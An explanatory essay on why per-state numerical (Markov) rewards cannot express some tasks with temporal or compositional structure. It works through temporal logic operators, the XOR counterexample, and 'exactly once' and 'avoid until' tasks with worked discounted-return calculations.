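# Why per-state numerical rewards are a limited way to represent tasks with temporal or compositional structure

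## Rewards, specifications and the claim under examination

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent needs to be told what to achieve, usually through a reward, which is a number it receives at every step. It tries to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. In chess, the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. For a robot learning to walk, engineers have used a reward proportional to its forward motion.

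In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (NeurIPS 2018), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues argued that per-state numerical rewards are a poor way to represent tasks that depend on the order of events or consist of several sub-tasks. They thought the problem was worst when the agent has to work out the task by watching someone else do it. They proposed instead to represent a task as a yes-or-no condition on everything the agent does from start to finish.

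### States, rewards and returns

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. These probabilities are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the present state and action. For example, if a robot moves on a grid of tiles, the state is the tile under the robot, the actions are moves north, south, east and west, and wind might give a move east a small chance of ending one tile further south. The environment does not specify the task, so the same grid could be used for a race or a patrol.

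As the robot moves, it produces a trajectory, the sequence of its states and actions. The history is the trajectory so far. A policy is the rule that gives the robot's next action, either from the current state alone or from the history.

The reward function specifies the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which a reward function takes the current state, the action and the next state, and returns one number. This is a Markov reward because it does not depend on anything that happened before the current step. An environment, a Markov reward and a discount factor together form a Markov decision process, the model on which most of the field is based.

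The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … along the trajectory (or its average, where chance plays a part). Suppose a move onto a plain tile earns −1, a move onto a charger earns 10, and γ is 0.9. A robot that crosses two plain tiles and reaches the charger on its third move has the return

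−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9² × 10 = −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

One extra plain tile on the way would reduce the return to 4.58, partly because of the penalty for the extra move and partly because the delay reduces the discounted value of the 10 points from 8.1 to 7.29. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets the discount differently, as a probability of 1 − γ at every step that the agent enters a "death" state and earns nothing more. With γ at 0.9, the robot survives to collect its third reward with probability 0.81, so the expected value of that reward is 0.81 × 10, the same 8.1 as before.

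Ding notes that if the transitions and the reward are both Markovian and do not change over time, then some policy that uses only the current state is optimal. An agent with such a reward therefore never needs memory to act optimally. If doing a task properly requires remembering something the state does not record, no Markov reward on those states can make an agent that remembers it earn more than the best agent that does not.

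### "Quantitative" and "Markovian"

The 2018 paper criticizes "quantitative Markovian" rewards. The phrase combines two restrictions that are easy to confuse but have different consequences.

A Markovian reward depends only on the current state, not on earlier ones. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) give the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Seeing the patient swallow a pill isn't enough to decide whether the robot deserves a reward, since this may be the second pill of the afternoon. They instead use a non-Markovian reward, which is a function of the whole sequence of states so far, and trace the idea to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996).

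"Quantitative" means that rewards are graded numbers that the agent adds up, so gains in one place can offset losses in another. A trajectory that does something forbidden and then collects enough reward elsewhere can end with a higher return than one that does nothing forbidden, unless the designer made the penalty large enough. The alternative is to judge the whole trajectory as pass or fail, which rules out such trade-offs.

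Either restriction can be dropped without the other. Thiébaux and colleagues drop only the first, so their rewards depend on history but are still numerical. They attach a number to each of several conditions on the history, and the agent earns the sum of the numbers whose conditions hold. "Never step on lava" drops only the second, because it is a pass-or-fail condition that an observer can check one step at a time without knowing how the robot got there. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues drop both, so where their representation does better than an ordinary reward, it takes some care to tell which change is responsible.

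### Specifications

They call a pass-or-fail condition a specification. For a fixed trajectory length τ, a specification is the set of trajectories of that length that count as doing the task. Equivalently, it is a function φ that gives a trajectory ξ the value 1 if ξ belongs to the set and 0 if it does not. They describe this function as a non-Markovian Boolean reward ("Boolean" meaning that it has only two values), so a specification is also an unusual kind of reward, and the dispute is over the form a reward should take.

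Transition probabilities do not appear anywhere in this definition. A later paper by the same first author makes something of that: Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, point out that changing the probabilities leaves the set of satisfying paths exactly as it was. (It can of course change how often an agent manages to produce one.)

The definition is also very permissive. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 state-action pairs and 40³ = 64,000 sequences of length three, and any subset of those sequences is a specification. Writing such sets out by hand is impractical, so people who work with specifications describe them in a formal language, usually temporal logic.

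### The temporal operators

Temporal logic is a family of languages for stating conditions on sequences of events. Amir Pnueli introduced it to the study of computer programs in 1977. Its formulas are built from propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "on a lava tile". Formulas combine propositions using "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", along with operators that refer to other moments in time. Three of the operators below apply forward from the present step, and three apply backward.

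| Operator | True at the present step if | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| always *a* | *a* holds now and at every later step | "From today on, the gate stays shut." |
| eventually *a* | *a* holds now or at some later step | "The parcel will arrive." |
| *a* until *b* | *b* holds now or later, and *a* holds at every step before that | "The baby will sleep until the doorbell rings." |
| historically *a* | *a* holds now and held at every earlier step | "The fridge has been cold the whole time." |
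| once *a* | *a* holds now or held at some earlier step | "She has been to Rome." |
| *a* since *b* | *b* held at some step up to now, and *a* has held at every step after it | "The door has been locked since the guard's last round." |

Some of these operators differ from their everyday English meanings. "Once" means at least once, so somebody who has been to Rome five times still satisfies it. The table uses a strong "until", which requires the doorbell to ring at some point. Thiébaux and colleagues use a weak "until", which also holds if the baby sleeps for ever and the doorbell never rings. "Since" is strong too, so if the guard has never made a round, the sentence about the door is false even if the door is locked. The past includes the present step, a convention that Ulus (2026) states in *Reelay*, a software framework for checking temporal conditions on running systems.

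"Since" is enough to define the other two backward-looking operators. "Once *a*" is the same as "true since *a*", where "true" is a condition that always holds, and "historically *a*" is the same as "it is not the case that once not-*a*". *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) gives both definitions and applies such formulas to a finite sequence by evaluating them at its last step. This works for judging a completed trajectory. Backward-looking operators also suit live monitoring, and Ulus restricts the framework to them so that it can give an answer at every step without waiting for later steps.

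### The gridworld

The running example of the 2018 paper is a small grid on which a robot moves north, south, east or west and senses the colour of the tile it is on. Yellow tiles are chargers, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water, and brown tiles dry the robot off. The task has two parts:

- The robot must reach some yellow tile and must never touch a red one.
- If the robot steps on a blue tile, it must visit a brown tile before it goes to a yellow one.

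In temporal logic the recharging part is "historically not red, and once yellow". The drying rule takes more work. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write it as

historically: if (yellow and once blue), then (not blue since brown).

In words, at every step so far, if the robot was on a charger and had ever been in the water, it had visited a drying tile and stayed out of the water after that.

Under this formula, the colour sequence blue, brown, yellow passes. Blue, yellow fails because the robot never dried off. Brown, blue, yellow has the same three colours as the passing sequence, but it fails because the robot visited the drying tile before it got wet. A robot that goes straight to yellow passes because the "if" part of the rule never applies. Blue, yellow, brown, yellow fails even though the robot is dry when it recharges the second time. It was wet the first time, and "historically"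 covers every step, so the trajectory fails whatever the robot does later.

That last case explains a remark in the paper about how much memory the drying rule needs. It needs two bits, one for whether the robot is wet now and one for whether it has ever recharged while wet. The robot's current tile doesn't determine either bit. A robot can step onto the same charger from the same neighbouring tile either wet or dry, and only the dry arrival is acceptable.

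### Learning from demonstrations, and the argument of 2018

It is often easier to demonstrate a task than to write it down, and inverse reinforcement learning is the established way of recovering a reward from demonstrations, which are trajectories that a person or another competent agent produced while doing the task. The learner assumes that the demonstrator was trying, at least approximately, to maximise the return from some unobserved reward function, and it looks for a reward function that would explain the trajectories. Traditionally, a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of its states. Once the learner has recovered a reward, it can pursue that reward in situations where no demonstration took place and where copying the demonstrator's moves would be useless. Demonstrations alone never determine the reward, however. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour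 optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Methods therefore need a further principle for choosing among rewards. A common one is maximum entropy, which amounts to assuming no more about the demonstrator's habits than the observed behaviour requires.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues keep this set-up but infer a specification instead of the reward that older methods infer. Their argument for this change has three premises.

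1. Temporal conditions cannot be written directly as rewards. A reward function is typically Markovian, so a requirement like the drying rule has no direct expression in it. One can put the history into the state (later researchers do so economically with reward machines, small automata that remember only what matters for the reward), but in general the number of states then grows exponentially. A learner has the further difficulty that the candidate tasks may depend on different parts of the history, so it does not know in advance which parts to keep.

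2. Rewards do not combine in a principled way. Given one reward for recharging without touching lava and another for the drying rule, there is no general recipe for a reward that stands for doing both. The obvious move is a weighted sum, and "wildly different behaviors" can come out of it depending on the relative scales of the two rewards and on the discount factor. People are also bad at foreseeing when a numerical reward will have consequences they did not intend.

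3. Learned rewards break under small changes to the environment. A reward that produces the right behaviour on one grid can produce the wrong behaviour on a nearly identical one; in the paper's own example, removing a single charger is enough to send the agent into the lava. A different discount factor might repair that case, but then someone has to supervise the repair, and learning the task automatically was supposed to make this unnecessary.

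The paper's conclusion is that quantitative Markovian rewards are a limited representation for tasks with temporal conditions or sub-tasks when an agent has to learn those tasks from demonstrations. This is narrower than a rejection of numerical rewards. The premise about temporal conditions concerns the "Markovian" part, the lack of memory, and would apply even to a reward that an engineer wrote by hand. The premise about combination concerns the "quantitative" part, the use and addition of graded numbers, and would hold even if every reward had perfect memory. Brittleness, as the paper presents it, is a fault in what a learning algorithm infers from behaviour. The example of brittleness leaves out the water and drying tiles, so it doesn't obviously involve either memory or the combining of sub-tasks.

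## What it means for a reward to express a task

Whether a Markov reward can express a task depends on what counts as a task. An engineer who wants one particular route across the grid needs less from the reward than one who wants it to rank every possible route correctly. The table lists four notions of a task, roughly from least to most demanding. "Value" means the expected return from the start state. Most of the results below concern stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state, and deterministic policies, which have one fixed action for each state.

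| A task is | A reward expresses the task if |
|---|---|
| one policy | no policy has a higher value |
| a set of acceptable policies | every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one (loose version), and all acceptable policies also have the same value (strict version) |
| an order on policies | their values put them in that order |
| an order on trajectories of a fixed length | their returns put them in that order |

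### One optimal policy

In the weakest sense, a reward expresses a task if it makes the desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that every stationary deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward. One such reward gives 0 when the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes in the current state, and −1 when it takes any other. Following the policy then earns a total of 0, and departing from it earns less.

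This works even for the drying rule of the 2018 gridworld. Suppose a designer picks a route through the water, over a brown tile and on to a charger. As long as the route never leaves the same tile in two different directions, a stationary policy can follow it, and a reward of 0 and −1 makes that policy optimal. But the designer had to apply the drying rule when choosing the route, and the reward encodes only the resulting moves.

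Skalse and Abate demand more than this because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, such as those in robotics. The reward therefore has to rank suboptimal policies sensibly too. The reward of 0 and −1 ranks them badly. A robot that takes a different route that also avoids the lava loses a point for nearly every move, while a robot that follows the prescribed route but steps into lava just before the end loses only one point (if the trial ends there).

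### Sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the three stronger notions. In its setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and writes a reward for a learning agent, Bob. Theorem 4.1 shows that for each notion there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses in that environment.

The theorem shows only that some environments have a set of policies that no reward can express. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate it as if every finite environment had such a set. That is too strong, because in a single-state environment, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set of policies.

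One example in the 2021 paper is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable: always north, always south, always east and always west. A Markov reward can make any one of them the best policy, but no Markov reward can rank all four above every other policy.

Skalse and Abate prove a condition that explains why the strict version fails. Leaving aside states that the agent never reaches, a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward only if it contains exactly the policies that follow some fixed list of allowed actions for each state. This is because an action's long-run value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards, does not depend on which optimal policy the agent follows elsewhere. If "always north" and "always east" are both optimal, then north and east are both allowed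 on every tile, so a policy that zigzags between them is also optimal. Whether a move east is right depends on which way the agent moved before, but a Markov reward cannot depend on earlier moves.

The same condition excludes tasks that require randomness. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if all three moves are optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

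### The XOR case

Abel and colleagues prove their theorem with a smaller environment that has two states and two actions. The environment is like a fixed track on which a robot shuttles between station 0 and station 1. At each station the robot presses button 1 or button 2, and the buttons have no effect on where it goes. The task is to use a different button at each station, a pattern known in logic as "exclusive or", or XOR. The policy π₁₂ presses button 1 at station 0 and button 2 at station 1, and the other three policies are named in the same way. π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable, while π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not.

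Since the buttons do not affect the robot's movements, it visits each station equally often under all four policies. Let d₀ and d₁ be the discounted numbers of visits. If the robot starts at station 0 and γ is 0.9, d₀ is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26, and d₁ is about 4.74. Writing R(0, 1) for the reward for pressing button 1 at station 0, and so on, the value of a policy that presses i at station 0 and j at station 1 is

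V_ij = d₀ R(0, i) + d₁ R(1, j).

Adding the values of the two unacceptable policies gives

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = d₀ [R(0, 1) + R(0, 2)] + d₁ [R(1, 1) + R(1, 2)].

The two acceptable policies collect the same four terms between them, so

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁.

Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, with value v. The sums V₁₁ + V₂₂ and V₁₂ + V₂₁ are equal, so both are 2v. Neither V₁₁ nor V₂₂ can be greater than v, the highest value, so both equal v. All four policies are then optimal, and the reward doesn't separate the acceptable ones from the unacceptable ones. No reward can express the loose version of the task either. If each acceptable policy had a higher value than each unacceptable one, V₁₂ + V₂₁ would be greater than V₁₁ + V₂₂, but the two sums are equal.

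This argument holds for any discount factor. Abel and colleagues add that changing the transition probabilities does not help either.

For a slightly different task, a reward can express the loose version but not the strict one. Suppose the robot may do anything except press button 2 at both stations. If the three acceptable policies all have the value v, the equation makes V₂₂ equal v as well, so no reward can express the strict version. A reward of 1 for button 1 and 0 for button 2 expresses the loose version, because the acceptable policies then have values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the unacceptable one has a value of 0.

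The XOR case also has a geometric explanation. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected discounted visits to each state-action pair. A policy's value is the sum of these coordinates weighted by the reward, so a threshold on value divides the space along a flat surface. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that a single reward and threshold can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. (The convex hull of some points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all.) The four button policies form the corners of a rectangle, with the acceptable ones at opposite corners. The two hulls are the rectangle's diagonals, which cross, so no single reward and threshold can separate the policies. Miura finds that two rewards, each with its own minimum,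 can separate them.

Abel and colleagues give another counterexample that is less significant. Its one acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither policy reaches. The two produce identical trajectories, so no reward can give them different values. Miura's definitions exclude such cases.

### Orders on policies and on trajectories

A set of acceptable policies has two ranks, good and bad. An order on policies can have as many ranks as there are policies, and in the version that Abel and colleagues use, Alice may leave some pairs unranked. On their 4 × 3 grid, which has a goal in one cell and a fire in another, "reach the goal as fast as possible" specifies what is best but not whether walking into the fire is worse than staying at the start for ever. An order can specify both. The strict version of a set is an order with two ranks, so the XOR case is also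 an order that reward cannot express.

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) use orders on stationary policies to compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards and temporal logic. They choose orders for the same reason as Skalse and Abate, and adapt the XOR order to show the limits of several of the 17.

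By this measure, reward can express some tasks that temporal logic cannot. A formula is either true or false of a trajectory. In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy produces one trajectory, so a formula can sort such policies into at most two ranks. It cannot put three of them in strict order, which a Markov reward can sometimes do.

Methods that score whole trajectories and compare average scores cannot express some other orders on policies. Suppose Alice wants a certain trajectory to occur with a probability of at least one half, but does not care how far above one half the probability is. Any score that favours the trajectory ranks a probability of 0.9 above 0.6, although she is indifferent between them. Specifications also score whole trajectories, so they cannot express her preference either. The fact that Markov rewards cannot express every order on policies is therefore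 a poor argument for replacing them with specifications.

An order on trajectories ranks them by what happened, regardless of which policy produced them. Abel and colleagues give the example of a task in which the agent should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal in under twenty. A specification, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define it, is a simple order on trajectories that ranks every passing trajectory above every failing one, so an order on trajectories is the notion of a task that best fits their 2018 argument.

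The XOR case also applies to trajectories of two steps, one at each station. The return is R(0, i) + γR(1, j), and adding the returns in pairs gives the same equation as before. Therefore, no Markov reward on those two states can reproduce the specification "press a different button at each station", even though it covers only two steps.

### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that take an environment and a task and either return a suitable reward or report that none exists. One of these algorithms handles the strict version of a set of acceptable policies.

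1. List the "fringe": every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. For each acceptable policy and each fringe policy, compute the expected discounted visits to each state-action pair. A policy's value is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward for that pair.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and require every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least a margin ε.
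4. Look for rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε can be greater than zero, return those rewards. Otherwise report that no reward exists.

All the requirements are linear in the unknown rewards, so this is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently.

In the XOR case, the fringe consists of π₁₁ and π₂₂. The program requires V₁₂ = V₂₁, V₁₁ + ε ≤ V₁₂ and V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₁₂. Adding the two inequalities gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ 2V₁₂. But 2V₁₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂, so ε cannot be positive and the program returns no reward.

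Checking only the fringe keeps the program small. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight neighbours that differ from it in one state. The fringe is enough because, by the policy improvement theorem, an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time without ever lowering the value. If the program succeeds, the optimal policy is acceptable, so such a path from an unacceptable policy must pass through the fringe before reaching the acceptable set. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, and every fringe policy is worse than every acceptable one.

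The same theorem gives a quick test that some tasks fail. Improving an acceptable policy must never produce an unacceptable one, so it must be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, with every policy along the way also acceptable. "Always north" and "always east" differ on every tile, and no policy between them is acceptable, so the task "always move in the same direction" fails even in the loose version.

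The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, but only if the rewards can be any numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that a variant restricting rewards to a finite set of values is NP-hard, so no efficient method for it is known. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities and a list of the acceptable policies. A designer who has both has little need for reinforcement learning, so the algorithm is mainly useful for testing what rewards can express.

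One reward that the algorithm produced was tested on the 4 × 3 grid, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The two policies chosen as acceptable were very cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire moves at right angles to its intended direction until a slip carries it past. With the designed reward, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, soon settled on one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly short of matching either, because that reward favours less cautious behaviour.

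### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues estimated how often inexpressible sets occur in small environments, since the counterexamples could be rare. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the algorithm on each. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They then varied one factor at a time: the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the size of the set, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

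In nearly every setting, some sets of policies were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in a set became less alike. The second trend would be expected if one-state changes have to link the policies. More sets were expressible in the loose version than the strict one. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

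The shares are weak evidence of how often real tasks are inexpressible, because people don't choose real tasks at random. Two randomly chosen policies will usually differ in several states and serve no common purpose. The policies that satisfy a sensible request may be much more alike, or they may differ as much as "always north" and "always east".

### Is a preference over policies a goal?

People rarely think of their goals as policies. Someone who sends a robot to recharge wants it to arrive dry and stay off the lava, and leaves the robot to work out a policy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) objects to the 2021 approach on roughly these grounds, although Abel co-wrote both papers. It argues that if a policy defines the goal, the agent has little left to work out, because it only has to carry out that policy or write it down in another form.

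Another approach defines a goal by preferences over histories and over probability distributions of histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, people would always prefer the histories it produces. On this view, the environment limits which histories can happen but does not define the goal.

Abel and Ho defend using preferences over policies to give rewards meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and very different numbers can represent the same preferences, so they conclude that the numbers must stand for a ranking of behaviour. This is a good reason to look for a ranking behind the numbers, but a ranking of histories would work equally well, and Abel and Ho treat policies as one choice among several.

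The way people teach gives better support for defining tasks in terms of policies. Abel and colleagues cite work by James MacGlashan and others, who found that the rewards people give a learning agent tend to depend on its whole policy, not only on what it has just done. Some goals are also about the policy itself. For example, being unpredictable at rock, paper, scissors is a property of how someone chooses moves, and it can't be proved from a single sequence of them.

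The choice between policies and histories only partly affects the 2018 argument. Switching to histories removes the counterexample with the unreachable state, because two policies that produce the same histories must rank equally, but the XOR counterexample remains. Someone who wants different buttons at the two stations prefers button 2 at station 1 if the robot has just pressed button 1, and button 1 if it has just pressed button 2. The preference between the same two continuations therefore depends on the previous step. Bowling and colleagues have an axiom that rules out such reversals, and they show that preferences must satisfy it, along with the usual axioms of expected utility, for a Markov reward to represent them.

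Subramani and colleagues leave open whether objectives that break such axioms are reasonable, and one could argue that they are irrational and that a reward need not express them. However, *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that an optimal policy can exist even for some preferences that no reward can express, including rewards that depend on the whole history. The reversal in the XOR case is also ordinary. Anyone who wants a robot to recharge when it is dry, but not when it is wet, has the same kind of preference if the state records only the robot's tile.

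## Tasks that depend on order: "until", "before" and "exactly once"

Many people want a robot to do things in a particular order, while few would ask it to press a different button at each of two stations. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019) collects 245 requirements for mobile robots from 306 robotics papers and derives 22 recurring patterns from them. One pattern, "past avoidance", keeps a robot out of a place until something else has happened, and another requires it to enter a place an exact number of times. Such templates are still in use, including "avoid until" in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026).

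Order is easy to get wrong even in a formal language. Menghi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should visit the kitchen and then the office. An engineer might write "eventually (kitchen, and eventually office)", but a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. To require the kitchen before any visit to the office, the engineer has to add "not office until kitchen".

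### Exactly once

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, consider a self-driving car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, to save time or petrol. Their environment is deterministic and has two states, which can be called the road and the station. From the road, the car can either stay on the road or turn into the station. From the station, it can only return to the road. In temporal logic, the task is "not at the station until (at the station, and from the next step on never there again)".

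A Markov reward for this task consists of only three numbers: *w* for driving on, *e* for entering the station and *l* for leaving it. Le and colleagues judge the car by its long-run average reward, which is the limit of the average reward per step as the trajectory gets longer. A car that visits the station once receives *e* and *l* once each and *w* at every other step. Two steps don't affect the long-run average, so it is *w*, the same as for a car that never visits the station. Any reward that makes the successful car optimal therefore also makes the car that never visits optimal, even if the designer knows exactly how the environment works.

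One might blame the average, which ignores anything that happens only a few times. The discounted return doesn't ignore such things, but it fails as well. (The paper does not include the following calculation.) Let V_never be the return of a car that never visits the station, V_always the return of one that turns off whenever it can, and V_once the return of one that turns off immediately and then stays on the road. A visit takes two steps and contributes *e* + γ*l*, so

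V_always = *e* + γ*l* + γ² V_always

V_once = *e* + γ*l* + γ² V_never.

The first equation gives *e* + γ*l* = (1 − γ²) V_always. Substituting this into the second gives

V_once = (1 − γ²) V_always + γ² V_never.

The return from one visit is thus a weighted average of the returns from two ways of failing, visiting endlessly (V_always) and never visiting (V_never). With γ at 0.9, the weights are 0.19 on V_always and 0.81 on V_never. An average cannot exceed both of its inputs, so a single visit is never the only best choice. If entering the station gives a reward of 1 and the other moves give 0, one visit returns 1 and endless visits return about 5.26. If entering gives a reward of −1 instead, one visit returns −1 and staying away returns 0. A designer can tune the rewards so that V_always equals V_never, but then all three returns are equal.

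Delaying the visit does not help either. If the car drives on for *n* steps before its one visit, its return is (1 − γⁿ) V_never + γⁿ V_once, which is also a weighted average of V_always and V_never.

The car faces the same choice, with the same future rewards, each time it is on the road, so if turning off is worthwhile the first time, it is worthwhile the second time. Ding's observation that there is always an optimal policy based only on the current state leads to the same conclusion. Under such a policy, the car turns off with the same probability at every step on the road. If that probability is zero, the car never visits the station. Otherwise, it almost surely visits infinitely many times. Every such policy therefore fails at the task, yet one of them is optimal whatever the reward. A car that remembers whether it has been to the station succeeds every time, and Le and colleagues repair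 the reward with a three-state reward machine that tracks whether the car has visited zero times, once or more than once.

A task that asks for less than "exactly once" can still require memory. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a two-state environment in which the agent earns a reward the first time a condition becomes true and nothing afterwards. This reward doesn't forbid a second visit, but it still requires one bit of memory to record whether the condition has been true before. With a Markov reward, the agent would earn the reward again on every return.

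### One room before another

"Before" is also a problem for policies without memory, though a less severe one. Suppose the kitchen and the office both open off one hall, and the robot returns to the hall after each room. To visit the kitchen first and the office second, it has to leave the hall through different doors on its first and second trips. A policy based on the current state alone can do this only by chance. If it picks the kitchen with probability 0.99 and the office with probability 0.01, the robot gets the order right 99% of the time, but after its first trip to the kitchen it takes an average of 100 more trips to reach the office. A robot with memory can always visit both rooms in the right order in two trips.

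No policy of this kind always succeeds, because one that never risks going to the office first never goes there at all. So, as with the petrol station, a Markov reward can't make the policies that always succeed better than all others.

### "Avoid X until Y"

Suppose a cleaning robot must keep off the carpet until it has wiped its wheels on a mat. Driving onto the carpet too early fails the task but does not stop the robot. The trajectory "mat, carpet" therefore succeeds, while "carpet, mat" fails. If each step on the carpet earns *x* and each step on the mat earns *y*, both trajectories have the undiscounted sum *x* + *y*, whatever values we choose for *x* and *y*.

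Discounting makes order matter by giving earlier events more weight, but that isn't enough to rank every successful trajectory above every failed one, as Abel and colleagues' order on trajectories requires here. (The calculations in the rest of this subsection do not come from a published source.) Suppose the mat, the carpet and the bare floor all touch, so that the robot can be on any of them at each step. The bare floor can earn 0, since adding the same number to all three rewards changes all returns of the same length equally. The mat's reward must be positive, because wiping the wheels and then staying on the floor has to earn more than doing nothing. Let it be 1.

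With γ at 0.9, three steps are enough to produce a contradiction:

- "Floor, floor, mat" passes and earns 0.81. "Carpet, mat, mat" fails and earns *x* + 0.9 + 0.81. For the first to rank higher, *x* must be below −0.9.
- "Mat, carpet, carpet" passes and earns 1 + 0.9*x* + 0.81*x*. Three steps on the floor fail and earn 0. For the first to rank higher, *x* must be above about −0.58.

No single penalty for being on the carpet satisfies both conditions. It must be large enough that the robot can't make up for an early visit by staying on the mat afterwards, yet small enough that permitted visits later on don't cancel the credit for using the mat first.

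If trajectories can go on for ever, the same reasoning gives exact bounds. The worst success that begins on the mat is "mat, then carpet for ever", which earns *y* + γ*x*/(1 − γ). It must beat staying on the floor for ever, so

*x* > −*y*(1 − γ)/γ.

The most rewarding failure that begins on the carpet is "carpet, then mat for ever", which earns *x* + γ*y*/(1 − γ). A robot can also succeed by waiting a very long time and then touching the mat once, which earns almost nothing. The failure must rank below all such late successes, so it cannot earn more than 0:

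*x* ≤ −*y*γ/(1 − γ).

Both bounds can hold only if γ is less than one half, in which case any *x* between them works. For instance, with γ at 0.4 and *y* at 1, *x* has to lie between −1.5 and about −0.67, so −1 works. With γ at 0.9 and the same *y*, *x* would have to be at most −9 and also greater than about −0.11.

The threshold is one half because the first visit to the mat or the carpet has to decide the result, whatever happens later. If the first step has a weight of 1, all later steps together have a weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ). This is less than 1 only when γ is below one half. When γ is 0.9, it is 9, so later events can outweigh the first one.

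Take the natural-looking choice of 1 for the mat and −1 for the carpet, with γ at 0.9. A robot that wipes its wheels and then spends three steps on the carpet has done nothing wrong, but its return is

1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 = −1.439,

which is worse than doing nothing. Meanwhile, a robot that dirties the carpet and then spends two steps on the mat earns 0.71. That is more than the 0.656 earned by a robot that waits four steps on the floor and then touches the mat.

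The threshold depends on the environment. If each visit lasts one step and successive visits are at least *k* steps apart, the requirement becomes γᵏ < ½. A gap of seven steps is enough for a discount factor of 0.9, and 69 steps for 0.99. Where visits can follow one another immediately, a designer can still meet the requirement by choosing γ below one half, but this makes the agent very short-sighted. At γ = 0.4, a reward ten steps away counts for about a ten-thousandth of its undiscounted value.

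The example is also a weaker objection if only the best policy matters. With rewards of 1 and −1, the robot does best by going straight to the mat and staying there, which satisfies the rule. The reward doesn't rank the other trajectories correctly, which matters if training stops before reaching the best policy. For "exactly once", by contrast, no Markov reward gives the highest return only to successful trajectories.

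### When the first event ends the episode

The difficulty with "avoid X until Y" disappears if the episode ends as soon as the robot touches X or reaches Y. Suppose X is lava that destroys the robot, Y is a charger where the trial stops, and the reward is 1 for reaching the charger and 0 otherwise. A robot that reaches the charger after *n* discounted steps earns γⁿ, and one that touches lava or never arrives earns 0. Every success ranks above every failure for any γ between 0 and 1, because no reward can follow the first event. The robot needs no memory, because the episode would already have ended if it had touched lava or reached the charger.

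Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, prove a version of this for environments with chance. They assume that both the goal states and the states to avoid are absorbing, meaning that the agent can never leave them once it has entered. The reward is 1 for every step in a goal state and 0 elsewhere. An agent that reaches the goal stays there and has a long-run average of 1, while any other agent has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability of reaching the goal before a state to avoid. (A discounted return would also depend on how soon the agent gets there, so it can favour a fast policy over a more reliable one.)

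Ávila and Junca (2018), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, had already shown that policies based only on the current state are enough to maximise this probability. When they added a separate limit on the chance of entering a state to avoid, they let the policy remember whether the agent had already entered that state. Omidi and colleagues point out that this memory is needed only if the agent may continue after entering the state.

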